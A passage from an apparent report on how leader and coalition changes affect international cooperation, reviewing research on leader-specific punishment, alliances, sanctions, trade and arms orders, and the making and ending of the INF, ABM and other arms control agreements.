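Both versions assume that everyone in a country wants the same thing. Alastair Smith, one of the two original authors, relaxed this assumption in *Political Groups, Leader Change, and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (2009). Groups in his model gain different amounts from cooperation, so only some can commit to it.

For example, suppose one party's supporters get 3 from a round of mutual restraint and the other's get only 2.2, perhaps because many of them work in weapons factories. If the other payoffs are the same, the first party meets the ordinary grim-trigger condition when δ is at least 0.5, but the second meets it only when δ is at least 0.9. At δ = 0.86, a foreign government could rely on restraint only while the first party was in power, unless fear of losing office made the second party show restraint too.

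Smith adds that a state may refuse to cooperate with one political group in another country to influence who governs there. Voters who want the benefits of cooperation then have a reason to elect the other group. For arms control this looks risky. If the shunned group wins anyway, it faces a rival that will build weapons regardless, so its best response is to build them too, even if it might otherwise have kept the agreement.

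### Evidence from trade and sanctions

Most theories of audience costs predict that democracies cooperate more than autocracies. The theory of leader-specific punishment also predicts that bad relations will recover when the leader responsible leaves office. Wolford, who developed the theory of the turnover trap, praised McGillivray and Smith's book in a review because predictions about leader change can distinguish their theory from competing explanations.

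Some colleagues doubted that governments aim punishments at individual leaders, so McGillivray and Smith ran laboratory experiments in which team leaders played a prisoner's dilemma on behalf of their teams. A change of leader gave teams an opportunity to start cooperating again. This shows that people can hold a leader responsible rather than the whole group, although students who took over a team did not inherit an army or a weapons laboratory, as a new national leader can.

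The main evidence from real states concerns trade. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) used data on trade between pairs of countries and counted relations as poor when trade fell significantly below its historical level. Pairs of democracies had fewer periods of poor relations than other pairs. When relations were poor, a change of leader restored trade in autocracies but had a much weaker effect in democracies. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because entrenched leaders are the ones who leave office with long disputes unresolved.

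But the same study found that a change of leader in an autocracy normally causes trade to decline, while trade with democracies stays fairly constant. Leader-specific punishment doesn't explain why a new leader would damage good relations, so McGillivray and Smith draw on a second theory, about the size of a leader's supporting coalition. An autocrat depends on a small group, and a successor often depends on a different group with different interests. A democratic leader needs the support of so many people that policy changes less from one leader to the next.

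The coalition theory could also account for some of the recoveries. A new autocrat may resume trade because new supporters profit from it, whether or not anyone abroad has forgiven the country. *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes* (Rosendorff and Smith, 2017) uses the same mechanism to explain why changes of leader also set off disputes at the World Trade Organization, especially in autocracies. New industries enter the ruling coalition and get new trade barriers to protect them.

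Sanctions come closer to the punishments in the model. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, studied 47 cases. They found that a change of leader in an undemocratic state was strongly related to the end of sanctions, but a change of leader in a democracy was not. This was true of both the states imposing sanctions and their targets. In the least democratic states imposing sanctions, a change of leader made the sanctions about twenty times as likely to end.

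Only the result for targets directly supports leader-specific punishment. A new leader in the country imposing sanctions has not forgiven anyone, so the change probably matters because that leader serves different supporters. The twentyfold estimate also comes from a small number of cases. McGillivray and Smith report that Krustev and Morgan found less support in a newer collection of 888 events, which includes threatened as well as imposed sanctions. McGillivray and Smith suggest that the newer events were smaller on average, but in their own first look at the data, leader change also predicted the end of sanctions fairly poorly.

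These studies give reasonable evidence that relations with autocracies often change when the autocrat is replaced, but much weaker evidence that targeted punishment is the reason. They also concern dealings that are easy to resume, such as trade, where years of bad relations give neither side a permanent advantage, whereas a secret weapons programme can.

### When the country keeps the weapon

Suppose that a leader cheats and loses office, and that the arsenal left behind gives the country an extra 0.5 a round and leaves its rival worse off, even after both sides return to restraint. At δ = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30 to the citizens. A breach followed by a change of leader is worth 4 − K in the first round and 3.5 in every later one, or 35.5 − K in total. The citizens therefore gain from the breach if K, their loss from replacing the leader, is less than 5.5.

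The victim now gets 2.5 a round from renewed restraint, which is still more than the 2 it would get from an arms race, so it agrees to the fresh start even though the breach leaves it permanently worse off. If the arsenal were worth more than 1 a round, the victim would do better to keep building. Changing the leader would then restore nothing, so citizens would have no reason to make sacrifices for it, and the leader would have nothing to fear from them.

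A leader who values office at 10 and expects to keep it would still hold back in the first case, because the country gains 5.5 from the breach while the leader loses 90. The danger comes from leaders who are about to leave anyway, because leader-specific punishment already lets them breach unpunished for one round, and retained weapons make that breach much more valuable.

The obvious remedy is to make dismantlement the price of a fresh start. The victim keeps building until the new government gives up whatever the old one gained. Whether the new government agrees depends on how useful the weapon would be if it refused. Let b be the extra payoff per round that the weapon gives its owner in an open race. Refusing is worth P + b a round and dismantling is worth R, so the successor dismantles only if

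b ≤ R − P.

With the standing payoffs, b can be at most 1. A smaller b also makes the citizens less willing to remove the cheat. If b is 0.5, they lose only half a point a round by keeping the cheat in office, and the most they will give up for a new leader falls from 9 points to 4.5.

Punishing the leader doesn't work when cheating gives the country a decisive lead. If winning outright is worth 6 a round, no successor will exchange it for 3, even if they disapprove of how the country got it. Voters could remove the leader responsible and still keep the lead. Punishing the leader therefore suits technologies where one round of cheating brings a modest advantage that the country can later give up.

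Some advantages are also impossible to give up. A state can dismantle missiles under inspection, but its engineers will still know how to build them. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb under Truman, no later president could have given up the knowledge of how to build one. A new government could instead pause development until its rival caught up, and both could then return to restraint. That would remove the advantage, but two states would have the dangerous technology instead of one. If an accident with the technology could also harm everyone, catching up could be worse than staying behind.

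### When the successor is no better

Removing a leader restores cooperation only if the next one wants to cooperate. McGillivray and Smith acknowledge this when they discuss the Palestinians. In 2002 the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon said that peace required a new Palestinian leadership. Yasser Arafat died in 2004, and his party, Fatah, lost the 2006 parliamentary election to Hamas. Under the simple version of the theory, this should have opened the way to negotiations, but Hamas sought the destruction of Israel.

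Citizens can foresee this kind of outcome. If a successor would honour the agreement with probability z, and would otherwise continue the arms race for good, the largest loss citizens will accept to remove a leader who cheated is z(R − P)δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, reducing z from 100% to 20% lowers this limit from 9 to 1.8. A leader whose main opponents also wanted the breach is therefore much safer breaking the agreement, and has less reason to keep it.

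The theory also assumes that citizens know a new leader would end the punishment. Smith (1999), in *Personalizing Crises*, argues that a government must declare such threats openly, because people who don't know the terms have less reason to act on them. With a secret weapons programme, the accusing government would also have to convince the cheating country's citizens that the programme exists, and it may not want to publish the intelligence that would persuade them.

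Punishing the leader also requires knowing whom to blame. McGillivray and Smith assume that one identifiable leader makes policy, and leave open whether the responsible party is a person, a cabinet, a political party or a whole bureaucracy. A large weapons programme can begin under one president, continue under the next and come to light under a third. If leaders have a 10% chance of leaving office each year, the one who started a programme has only a 53% chance of still being in office six years later. With a 25% chance of leaving each year, this falls to 18%. If a rule punished only the leader who gave the order, there would often be nobody left in office to punish. Punishing whoever is in office when the programme comes to light would give new leaders a good reason not to look too closely at the programmes they inherited.

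Punishing parties as well as individual leaders would help both when a leader is about to leave office and when a breach is discovered late. Suppose a party expects to win half of all elections, but is sure to lose the next one if its president is caught cheating. With the earlier example's δ of 0.66 from one term to the next, the party would lose a third of the value of a term in office if the president were caught. If the breach gains the party one point, it will want to restrain its president as long as a term is worth about 3 points or more. The party still needs a way to control a president who will never face the voters again. The other side must also be willing to treat an innocent successor from the same party as guilty until the party has spent some time out of office.

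In a one-party state, citizens may have no opposition to turn to, and punishing the party amounts to punishing the country, as ordinary grim trigger does. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet thermonuclear test. If the Soviet thermonuclear programme had broken an agreement with the United States, a rule aimed at individual leaders would have required the United States to forgive the violation when Stalin died, even though the same party went on to test the bomb. A rule aimed at the party would have continued the punishment until the party lost power in 1991.

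## What statistics show about commitments under new leaders

The reliability of a rival country's promise depends partly on how often new governments drop the commitments they inherit. Political scientists have studied this for alliances, United Nations votes, economic sanctions, trade and arms purchases. Arms control agreements are much rarer, so most of the statistics concern other kinds of commitment.

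### Which new leaders count as a change

Researchers first need to distinguish a change of supporting coalition from a mere change of leader. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced a dataset, CHISOLS, that makes this distinction for every country with more than 500,000 people. The first version covered 169 countries and 2,412 leaders from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). In a democracy, the coalition changes when the new leader comes from a different party. In an autocracy, it changes when one ruling clique or regime replaces another, so a prince succeeding his father or a general taking over from another member of the same junta does not count.

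By this test, about half of all leader changes are also coalition changes. Coalition changes are more common in democracies, but they often happen in autocracies too, even without a coup or a large change in institutions.

The test is fairly crude. It counts Eisenhower's succession to Truman as a change but not Gorbachev's rise, so in the data Gorbachev's reforms look like the work of an unchanged coalition. Parties can also share power. A strict party test would count it as a change when Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, succeeded the Christian Democrat Angela Merkel in Germany in 2021. But Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, says she expected little to change because the Social Democrats had already governed alongside Merkel. If errors like these are random, they make the effect of a coalition change look smaller than it is.

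### Alliances, votes, sanctions and trade

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines when members of two-state alliances from 1919 to 2001 abandoned them before their scheduled end. Early exits were more likely after a new coalition took power in an autocracy, but a new coalition in a democracy had no effect on their probability.

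Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that countries voted differently in the UN General Assembly after a change of coalition, and that this was especially true of autocracies. Alliances are usually treaties, which are legally awkward to leave, but a government can change its UN votes at once without breaking any law or asking its legislature. The steadiness of democracies therefore can't come from treaty law alone. International circumstances don't seem to explain the shifts in voting. According to Old Dominion University's summary of their work, Bryan Rooney and a co-author found that leader turnover affected UN voting across a wide range of international conditions.

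In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes compared four policy areas, using data extended to 2018. They chose areas that differ in how much they divide society and how freely a leader can act.

| Area | What they measured | Limits on a new leader | What happened after a change of coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Whether a state ended an alliance | Treaty law, often the legislature | More change, mainly in autocracies |
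| UN voting | Shifts in voting from year to year | Very few | More change, mainly in autocracies |
| Sanctions | Whether a state ended sanctions it had threatened or imposed | Sometimes the legislature or the UN | More change, but only with the United States left out |
| Trade | Changes in imports between pairs of states | Trade agreements, in some cases | More change in democracies and autocracies alike |

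Including the United States changes the sanctions result because it keeps its sanctions in place so steadily from one president to the next. It must account for a large share of the cases to make that much difference. The result without it is probably a better guide to other countries. The American record suggests that a change of party in Washington has had little effect on sanctions.

Trade is the clearest exception to the steadiness of democracies. This result seems to conflict with McGillivray and Smith's earlier finding that trade with democracies stays fairly constant when leaders change. But they studied leader changes in general, so successors from the same party may have hidden the effect of successors from a different party.

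These studies show that a new coalition raises the risk of change, but not that new governments usually abandon the commitments they inherit. Even a large increase in a small risk can leave most commitments in place.

### Why democracies might be steadier

Mattes gives two explanations. One is that a new leader's supporters may overlap with the predecessor's. A leader in a two-party democracy needs the support of about half the voters, while an oligarch might need 5% of the population. If leaders drew their supporters at random, half of the democratic leader's supporters would also have supported the predecessor, compared with one in twenty of the oligarch's. Leaders don't draw supporters at random, but a leader who needs many supporters has more reason to keep policies that the last leader's supporters liked. Mattes thinks this is partly why Joe Biden kept much of Donald Trump's trade policy,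 since both wanted the votes of blue-collar workers.

The other explanation is that democratic institutions stop leaders from doing what they want. Trump often attacked NATO, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. Congress also prevented him from lifting sanctions on Russia. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Officials can also slow a leader down. Rodrigo Duterte announced that the Philippines would move away from the United States and towards China, but the American alliance was so embedded in the Philippine bureaucracy that the move largely did not happen.

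Legislatures and courts have little control over UN votes, so overlap between successive leaders' coalitions is the more likely reason why democracies vote consistently. But trade policy shifts in democracies even though trade agreements are often legally binding. This may be because trade has obvious winners and losers, so two large coalitions can overlap a great deal and still disagree about it.

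An arms agreement may survive a change of party, much as UN voting patterns do, if few voters care about it and both parties' supporters want roughly the same thing. Trade is the better comparison if one party relies on regions that build the weapons or makes opposition to the agreement part of its appeal.

### Are democracies better allies?

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued that majorities in a democracy shift, and leaders who answer to a new majority may have little interest in keeping a promise made to please the old one. They looked at whether states joined their allies' wars and concluded that democracies were less likely to do so than other states.

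This does not directly contradict the finding that democracies rarely end alliances early, because a government can stay in an alliance for decades and then fail to fight when its ally is attacked. Staying in an alliance requires little in peacetime, so a long alliance is weak evidence of what a government would do in a war.

The studies also differ on whether they count the risk after each change of coalition or the total risk over time. Democracies change coalitions more often, so they can be steadier after each change without being more reliable overall. As an invented example, suppose a democracy changes coalition every eight years on average, and each change has a 10% chance of ending an agreement. The yearly risk is 1.25%. An autocracy that changes coalition every 25 years, with a 30% chance each time, has a yearly risk of 1.2%. A foreign government therefore needs to know both how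 often coalitions change and how likely each change is to end an agreement. With the standing payoffs and δ = 0.9, restraint easily survives either country's risk if a breach comes to light within a year. If a breach can stay hidden for six years, restraint survives only when the yearly risk is below about 1%, and both countries exceed that.

*Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun 2007) comes closer to measuring overall reliability. It covers alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989 and finds that members were more likely to break them when the balance of power shifted, when a member's political institutions changed or when a member joined a new alliance. After accounting for those changes, democracies were less likely to break an alliance. So were states that had tied the alliance to other matters, perhaps because they would have lost more by breaking it.

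Democracies may also have a better record because they make promises that are easier to keep. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined alliances from 1815 to 2003 and argued that democratic leaders expect to suffer for breaking their word, so they design alliances with obligations they can meet. Democracies' good record would then partly reflect which promises they make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about undemanding treaties applies here too.

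Researchers disagree most sharply about whether democracy causes this reliability at all. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) accept that democracies form longer-lasting alliances and honour them more often, but attribute this to geopolitics and to states' opportunities to break their commitments. They cite NATO, where shared democracy did little to reassure the members most exposed to Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine, Biden promised to defend "every inch" of the alliance's territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60%.

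On this view, a democracy facing a different threat might behave much like an autocracy. If Leeds and Mattes are right, its institutions would still slow it down. The two explanations are hard to separate with historical data because democracies are concentrated in certain regions and alliances.

### Arms orders barely change

If new leaders change their countries' foreign policies, one would expect arms suppliers to become more careful about selling to them. A supplier doesn't know what a new leader will do with the weapons, and in the worst case may have to fight against them. Mehrl tested this in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (2025), using orders for major weapons from 1950 to 2022. He used orders rather than deliveries because a weapon may arrive years after it was bought, when a different government is in power.

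Mehrl looked only at countries from which a buyer had recently ordered weapons, and checked whether the buyer placed at least one new order with each of them each year. Myanmar, for example, had eleven such suppliers in the five years before its February 2021 military coup. He allowed for fixed differences between pairs of countries, for events that affected all countries in a given year, and for wealth, military spending, wars and alliances.

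A change of leader had no clear effect. In the fullest version of the analysis, a change of coalition reduced a supplier's chance of receiving an order by 1.5 percentage points, a drop Mehrl considers negligible. Judging by his figures, suppliers otherwise received an order in roughly a quarter of years. The result was similar for each country's biggest suppliers.

Mehrl had also expected larger effects in autocracies, especially where one person held most of the power. In that part of the analysis, the few estimates that were statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely, came from countries without an autocrat or where the autocrat's power was not highly personal. These estimates were also very small, so they are weak evidence that democracies are less steady buyers.

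His suggested explanation is that suppliers keep selling to hold on to their influence. China continued to arm Myanmar after the coup, although several smaller suppliers apparently stopped. If he is right, a commitment can survive a change of government partly because the other country works to preserve it. But the analysis records only whether a country ordered anything, so a buyer that cut its orders from fifty aircraft to five would count as consistent.

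### How rivalries end

Studies of rivalry are more relevant to mutual restraint. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) used the same coalition data and found that a rivalry was much more likely to end when one side's supporting coalition changed. A change of regime had a separate effect.

Saunders (2023), in *A certain gamble*, disagrees about coalitions. He examined rivalries from 1919 to 2010 and found that neither a change of coalition nor an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, made a rivalry more likely to end. Changes to governing institutions did make an end more likely, whether they made the country more democratic, less democratic or neither.

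Saunders explains this as a problem of trust. A new leader may want better relations, but the rival can't be sure the leader is sincere or how long the new policy will last. New institutions are harder to undo, so the rival can take a bigger risk.

Both studies try to separate the effects of coalitions from those of institutions, so their disagreement may come from how they measure institutional change. Saunders includes reforms that make a country neither more nor less democratic. A study using a narrower measure would miss some of these reforms and attribute their effects to any new coalition that arrived at the same time.

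It is also hard to show that new institutions cause peace, because an economic collapse can both bring down a regime and leave the country too weak to continue a rivalry. Countries can also limit weapons while they remain rivals. The American and Soviet governments agreed to limits in 1972 and 1987, though neither had replaced its political system. Saunders's result is therefore more discouraging for lasting friendship than for an agreement that each side can verify.

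### Polarization and weaker checks

Leeds and Mattes's results are averages over a century, and conditions in some democracies have changed. In Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, Leeds says that Britain's exit from the European Union and some of Trump's decisions may be exceptions to the historical pattern. Mattes is more worried that polarization could weaken the reasons for that pattern. If few voters remain in the centre, leaders have less reason to move there. A new government may also reverse policies because its opponents made them, even when its supporters gain nothing from the reversal.

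Polarization weakens the effect of overlap even when coalitions stay large. Suppose 45% of voters always support one party, 45% always support the other, and the remaining 10% swing together and decide each election. A new winner then has 55% of the vote, but only 18% of those supporters voted for the predecessor. The swing voters may still pull both parties towards the centre, unless a party thinks it can win by turning out more of its loyal supporters.

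A compromise between parties can also collapse if their supporters like to see policy reversed. In the earlier example based on Alesina's model, two equally strong parties keep to their compromise even though the governing party would immediately gain 0.25 by breaking it. Suppose that a party's supporters also reward it by an amount u in every term in which it imposes its own policy. The compromise then survives only if u is below about 0.12, so a reward half as large as the immediate gain is enough to end it, even though neither party's views on arms have changed.

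Mattes also worries about democratic backsliding, in which governments exclude some voters and weaken the legislatures, courts and officials that could restrain them. The leader then needs fewer supporters and faces fewer obstacles, so the country loses both sources of steadiness.

In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), the political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that extreme partisanship erodes the advantages democracies usually have in foreign policy, including their ability to keep policy stable and honour commitments. Her argument is compatible with the century-long averages, because most of the elections in the data took place in countries and periods with milder partisanship. An average over all of them is therefore weak evidence about the most polarized democracies today.

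The United States offers evidence for both sides. Mattes points out that Biden continued Trump's trade war with China and his withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that Trump never left NATO. But in his first term Trump left the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over its members' territory. Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021, and Trump ordered another withdrawal when he returned to office in 2025. The four measures that Leeds and Mattes chose would mostly miss exits like these, so they may make a country look steadier than it would be in agreements that a president can leave unilaterally.

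### From friends to rivals

The distinction between a new leader and a new coalition should also apply to arms agreements, because it concerns whose interests a government serves. A foreign government would learn more from who supports the incoming party than from the change of president. Other results are harder to apply to these agreements.

Everyone can see when a state leaves an alliance early, but a new government that wants to escape an arms limit can stay in the agreement and cheat. Data on formal exits would count it as keeping its commitment. Institutions may also do less to preserve arms limits than alliances. Officials who work with an ally every day have reasons to protect the alliance, as in the Philippines, but weapons laboratories and military services may welcome the end of a limit on their own work.

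Steady policy can even make restraint between rivals harder. Congress constrained the same president when he wanted to weaken NATO and when he wanted to lift sanctions on Russia. Institutions that preserve commitments to allies can also preserve punishments of enemies, so a rival may doubt that a new president can deliver the rewards promised for good behaviour.

The direction of change may also differ between allies and rivals. An ally usually deals with an unusually friendly government, so a successor with more ordinary views makes relations worse. Between bitter rivals, such a successor could improve them. But if the rivals' restraint depends on one exceptionally conciliatory leader, the next leader is likely to be less committed to it, as with allies.

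The alliance studies also suggest that a democratic leader from a new coalition is fairly safe to deal with, but *Same as the Old Boss?* places the same kind of leader among the riskier ones when the two countries are rivals. An ally can usually wait to see how the new leader behaves, but a rival that fears a breakout may have to decide within the new government's first months whether to keep holding back.

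## Arms control treaties under successive governments

### Why doubt can lead to a deal

Vaynman (2026) argues that rival states are more likely to sign an arms control agreement when domestic political volatility in one makes the other less sure how it will behave. She defines volatility as any significant change in a country's politics that could alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests. For example, a government that was 90% sure its rival would break an agreement might become only 60% sure after a new leader takes over there. It would still think cheating is more likely than not. Vaynman's argument requires only that the government become less confident, even if it can't tell whether the new leader is better or worse than the last.

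The effect of a change of government on arms control depends on how the two states saw each other before it. States that trust each other often hold back without a written agreement, because monitoring costs money and can expose secrets. When one of them becomes harder to predict, the other hedges by seeking a formal agreement with light checks, such as exchanges of reports. States that expect each other to cheat sign nothing. If one of them becomes harder to predict, the other may risk an agreement because cooperation might now work, but only with intrusive inspections.

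Suppose an arms race is worth 2 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 3. A state that holds back while a dishonest rival cheats gets 1 with no monitoring, 1.4 with light monitoring and 1.9 with inspections, which catch the cheating sooner. Light monitoring reduces the state's payoff by 0.05 and inspections reduce it by 0.25, whether or not the rival is honest.

| Chance that the rival is honest | Arms race | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
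|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.76 | Arms race |
| 40% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 | 2.09 | Intrusive inspections |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.63 | 2.53 | Light monitoring |
| 90% | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.64 | Informal restraint |

A small loss of trust, from 90% to 80%, is enough to make a formal agreement worthwhile. A suspicious state whose trust in its rival rises from 10% to 40% will accept inspections, even though it still expects the rival to cheat.

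Volatility can also threaten an existing agreement. If confidence falls from 80% to 40%, light monitoring is no longer enough, and the two sides must negotiate inspections or lose the agreement. Vaynman's theory concerns states that start without a formal agreement, so it is better at explaining why they sign one than how long they keep it.

### Testing the theory on two centuries of agreements

Vaynman tested the theory on her own dataset of agreements between adversaries, which covers 1816 to 2007 in her 2014 dissertation. She compared pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, and recorded two kinds of volatility: changes of leader or cabinet, and outbreaks of demonstrations, riots or strikes. She estimated how volatility affected the odds that a pair would sign an agreement, then how it affected the amount of monitoring they chose.

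Vaynman found that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely, after accounting for other influences on arms control. The effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship between the two states, as the theory predicts. Her measure also counts Gorbachev's rise as a change, unlike the coalition data behind the alliance studies. But arms control agreements are so rare that even if the odds doubled, most pairs of rivals would still be without one in any given year.

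It is harder to show that uncertainty is the reason states sign. Vaynman notes that unrest may force a government to choose between welfare and the military. A leader may also lose power because an arms race has exhausted the country. In both cases that country really has more to gain from restraint than before, and its rival may sign because it has noticed this, not because it has become less certain. Vaynman answers that governments usually judge such changes poorly while they are happening.

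Vaynman's case studies include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and an election that brought a new party to power in Israel. She also examines an example of hedging, the Lahore Declaration of 1999. After changes of government in both countries, India and Pakistan agreed in the declaration to warn each other of missile tests. A few months later their armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir. Light agreements like this can reduce misunderstandings about missiles without settling the states' other disputes.

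### How doubt helped to produce the INF Treaty

Vaynman's main case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO decided both to deploy new American missiles in Europe and to offer talks. The talks opened in Geneva in 1981, and Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this type. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but their governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

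Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. The first two successions, from Leonid Brezhnev to Yuri Andropov and from Andropov to Konstantin Chernenko, produced no treaty. Vaynman treats Gorbachev's arrival as different because it brought wider changes in leadership and policy. That is reasonable, but it means a new leader alone is not enough. The theory would be easier to test if it included a rule for telling, at the time, which successions will make foreign governments doubt their old beliefs.

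On 10 September 1987, Reagan's senior advisers met in his Miami hotel room with a list of unresolved issues, headed by how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether Gorbachev's government intended to keep to limits on weapons. A treaty still had a point because not all of them were convinced of Soviet bad faith, but their doubts increased the need for inspectors.

There is less evidence from Moscow. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers wrote about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in that year's congressional elections. Vaynman infers that they must have wondered whether the United States was becoming more serious about restraint, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

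Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The terms were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, and Vaynman considers whether American pressure produced them or Gorbachev simply wanted something different from his predecessors. Gorbachev's own preferences seem indispensable, because no amount of American uncertainty would have made Brezhnev's government accept such unequal cuts. Uncertainty better explains why the Americans signed with a government they didn't trust, and why both sides accepted inspections.

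### Restraint that outlasted its makers

Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, and he refused to ratify it once in office. Yet both governments largely kept to its limits for years. Reagan would usually be classed as a hostile successor, but he could reject the treaty in public and still see that an unlimited arms race would leave the United States worse off. Repeated-game theory predicts this kind of behaviour.

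Arms control survived even the end of the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, which cut long-range nuclear forces, in July 1991. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. The breakup delayed the treaty, but negotiators brought it into force in December 1994.

In September 1991 Bush also announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and Asia. Gorbachev replied with similar steps within weeks. Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Russia, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them. Neither side could verify the other's cuts, but by one estimate they took 17,000 weapons out of service.

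This looks like the large opening gesture that theorists of tacit bargaining recommend. However, the payoffs were unusual. Neither government had a strong temptation to cheat, because Washington feared that the disintegrating Soviet state would lose control of its weapons, and both governments had few reasons to keep them. The restraint may also have weakened later. The American government's 2018 nuclear policy review listed these promises among the commitments that Russia was rejecting or avoiding.

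### Why states leave agreements openly

In the running example, a state that cheats gains because its rival is still holding back. A state that announces its withdrawal months ahead gives up this advantage, because its rival can start building on the same day it does. The withdrawing state then gets 2 a round instead of the 3 it would get by staying, so leaving openly never benefits it, whatever δ is.

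Governments do leave treaties openly, so their situation must differ from the example. A government may now prefer open competition to restraint, perhaps because it has different supporters, the technology has changed or a third power is catching up. It may believe that its rival is already cheating, in which case staying brings 1 and leaving brings 2. Or it may think the rival is too weak to respond and hope to collect 4 for many years. These are possible reasons to look for in the agreements that ended between 2002 and 2026.

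| Agreement | Leaders who made it | How it ended | Had the other side cheated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev | The younger Bush withdrew the United States, 2002 | Yes, in the 1980s, but it had since complied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Trump withdrew the United States, 2019 | Yes, according to Washington; Moscow denied it |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Obama, Rouhani and leaders of five other powers | Trump withdrew the United States, 2018 | No |
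| New START, 2010 | Obama and Medvedev | Putin suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | Russia made no clear case that America had |

### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. A side that could shoot down most of the other's missiles would have a decisive lead, because it could attack without much fear of retaliation. A 1974 amendment allowed each side up to 100 interceptors at a single site.

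The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a Soviet violation in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built a prohibited radar near Krasnoyarsk. Reagan's government protested but kept the treaty and continued negotiating about other weapons, and Soviet leaders later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. No comparable dispute existed when George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, so cheating does not explain why the treaty ended.

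A better explanation is that the United States had acquired other enemies with missiles. In *The End of Arms Control?*, Brooks (2020), the chief American negotiator of START I, says that Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build a national defence against North Korea and Iran. American officials thought they could stop these countries' crude missiles and did not want to rely on deterring governments they understood poorly. The treaty prohibited defending the whole country, so it ruled out this system even though the system had only 44 interceptors by 2020, well under the treaty's limit of 100.

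The change of party in Washington affected when the treaty ended, and Bush's preferences may have been decisive. A lasting change in what American politicians wanted kept it from returning. Bill Clinton had tried to save the treaty with a 1997 agreement on which shorter-range defences it permitted, but Republicans in Congress were demanding a national system. Bush sided with them within a year of taking office. The Democrats never reversed his decision, though Barack Obama cancelled a planned site in Poland and put regional defences in Europe instead. Brooks writes that neither the Senate of 2020 nor any plausible later one would ratify a treaty limiting missile defence.

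Russia's response was much milder than grim trigger. It abandoned START II the day after the American withdrawal became final, but that treaty had never taken effect, and only weeks earlier Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. Russia was poor and could not have afforded a race. Its retaliation came slowly. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, which he described as an answer to American missile defence. Brooks calls the dispute over these defences the most serious obstacle to any later agreement. American leaders in 2001 could reasonably have expected little harm from leaving, and they were right for about a decade.

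### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ending comes closest of the four to the repeated-game account, because one side apparently cheated and the other eventually stopped cooperating. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. American officials believed the tests had started as early as 2008. Russia denied the violation and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. NATO governments accepted the American finding, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

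The punishment was very slow. With this report's standard payoffs and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a country that builds unanswered for 11 years and then enters a race gets 33.7, compared with 30 for permanent restraint. These figures only illustrate how delay can make cheating worthwhile, because Russia's real payoffs are unknown and the United States did impose some penalties before 2019.

Obama's officials accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in it, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. Donald Trump withdrew on much the same evidence. The change of government therefore mattered, but mainly because the violation gave a successor hostile to the treaty a reason to leave. Trump had no such violation to cite when he abandoned the Iran deal.

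China's rise also mattered, because the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Trump mentioned this when he announced his plan to leave. The American army first deployed its new launcher for such missiles overseas in 2024, to the Philippines. Putin had made a similar complaint in 2007, objecting that several of Russia's neighbours were developing missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up.

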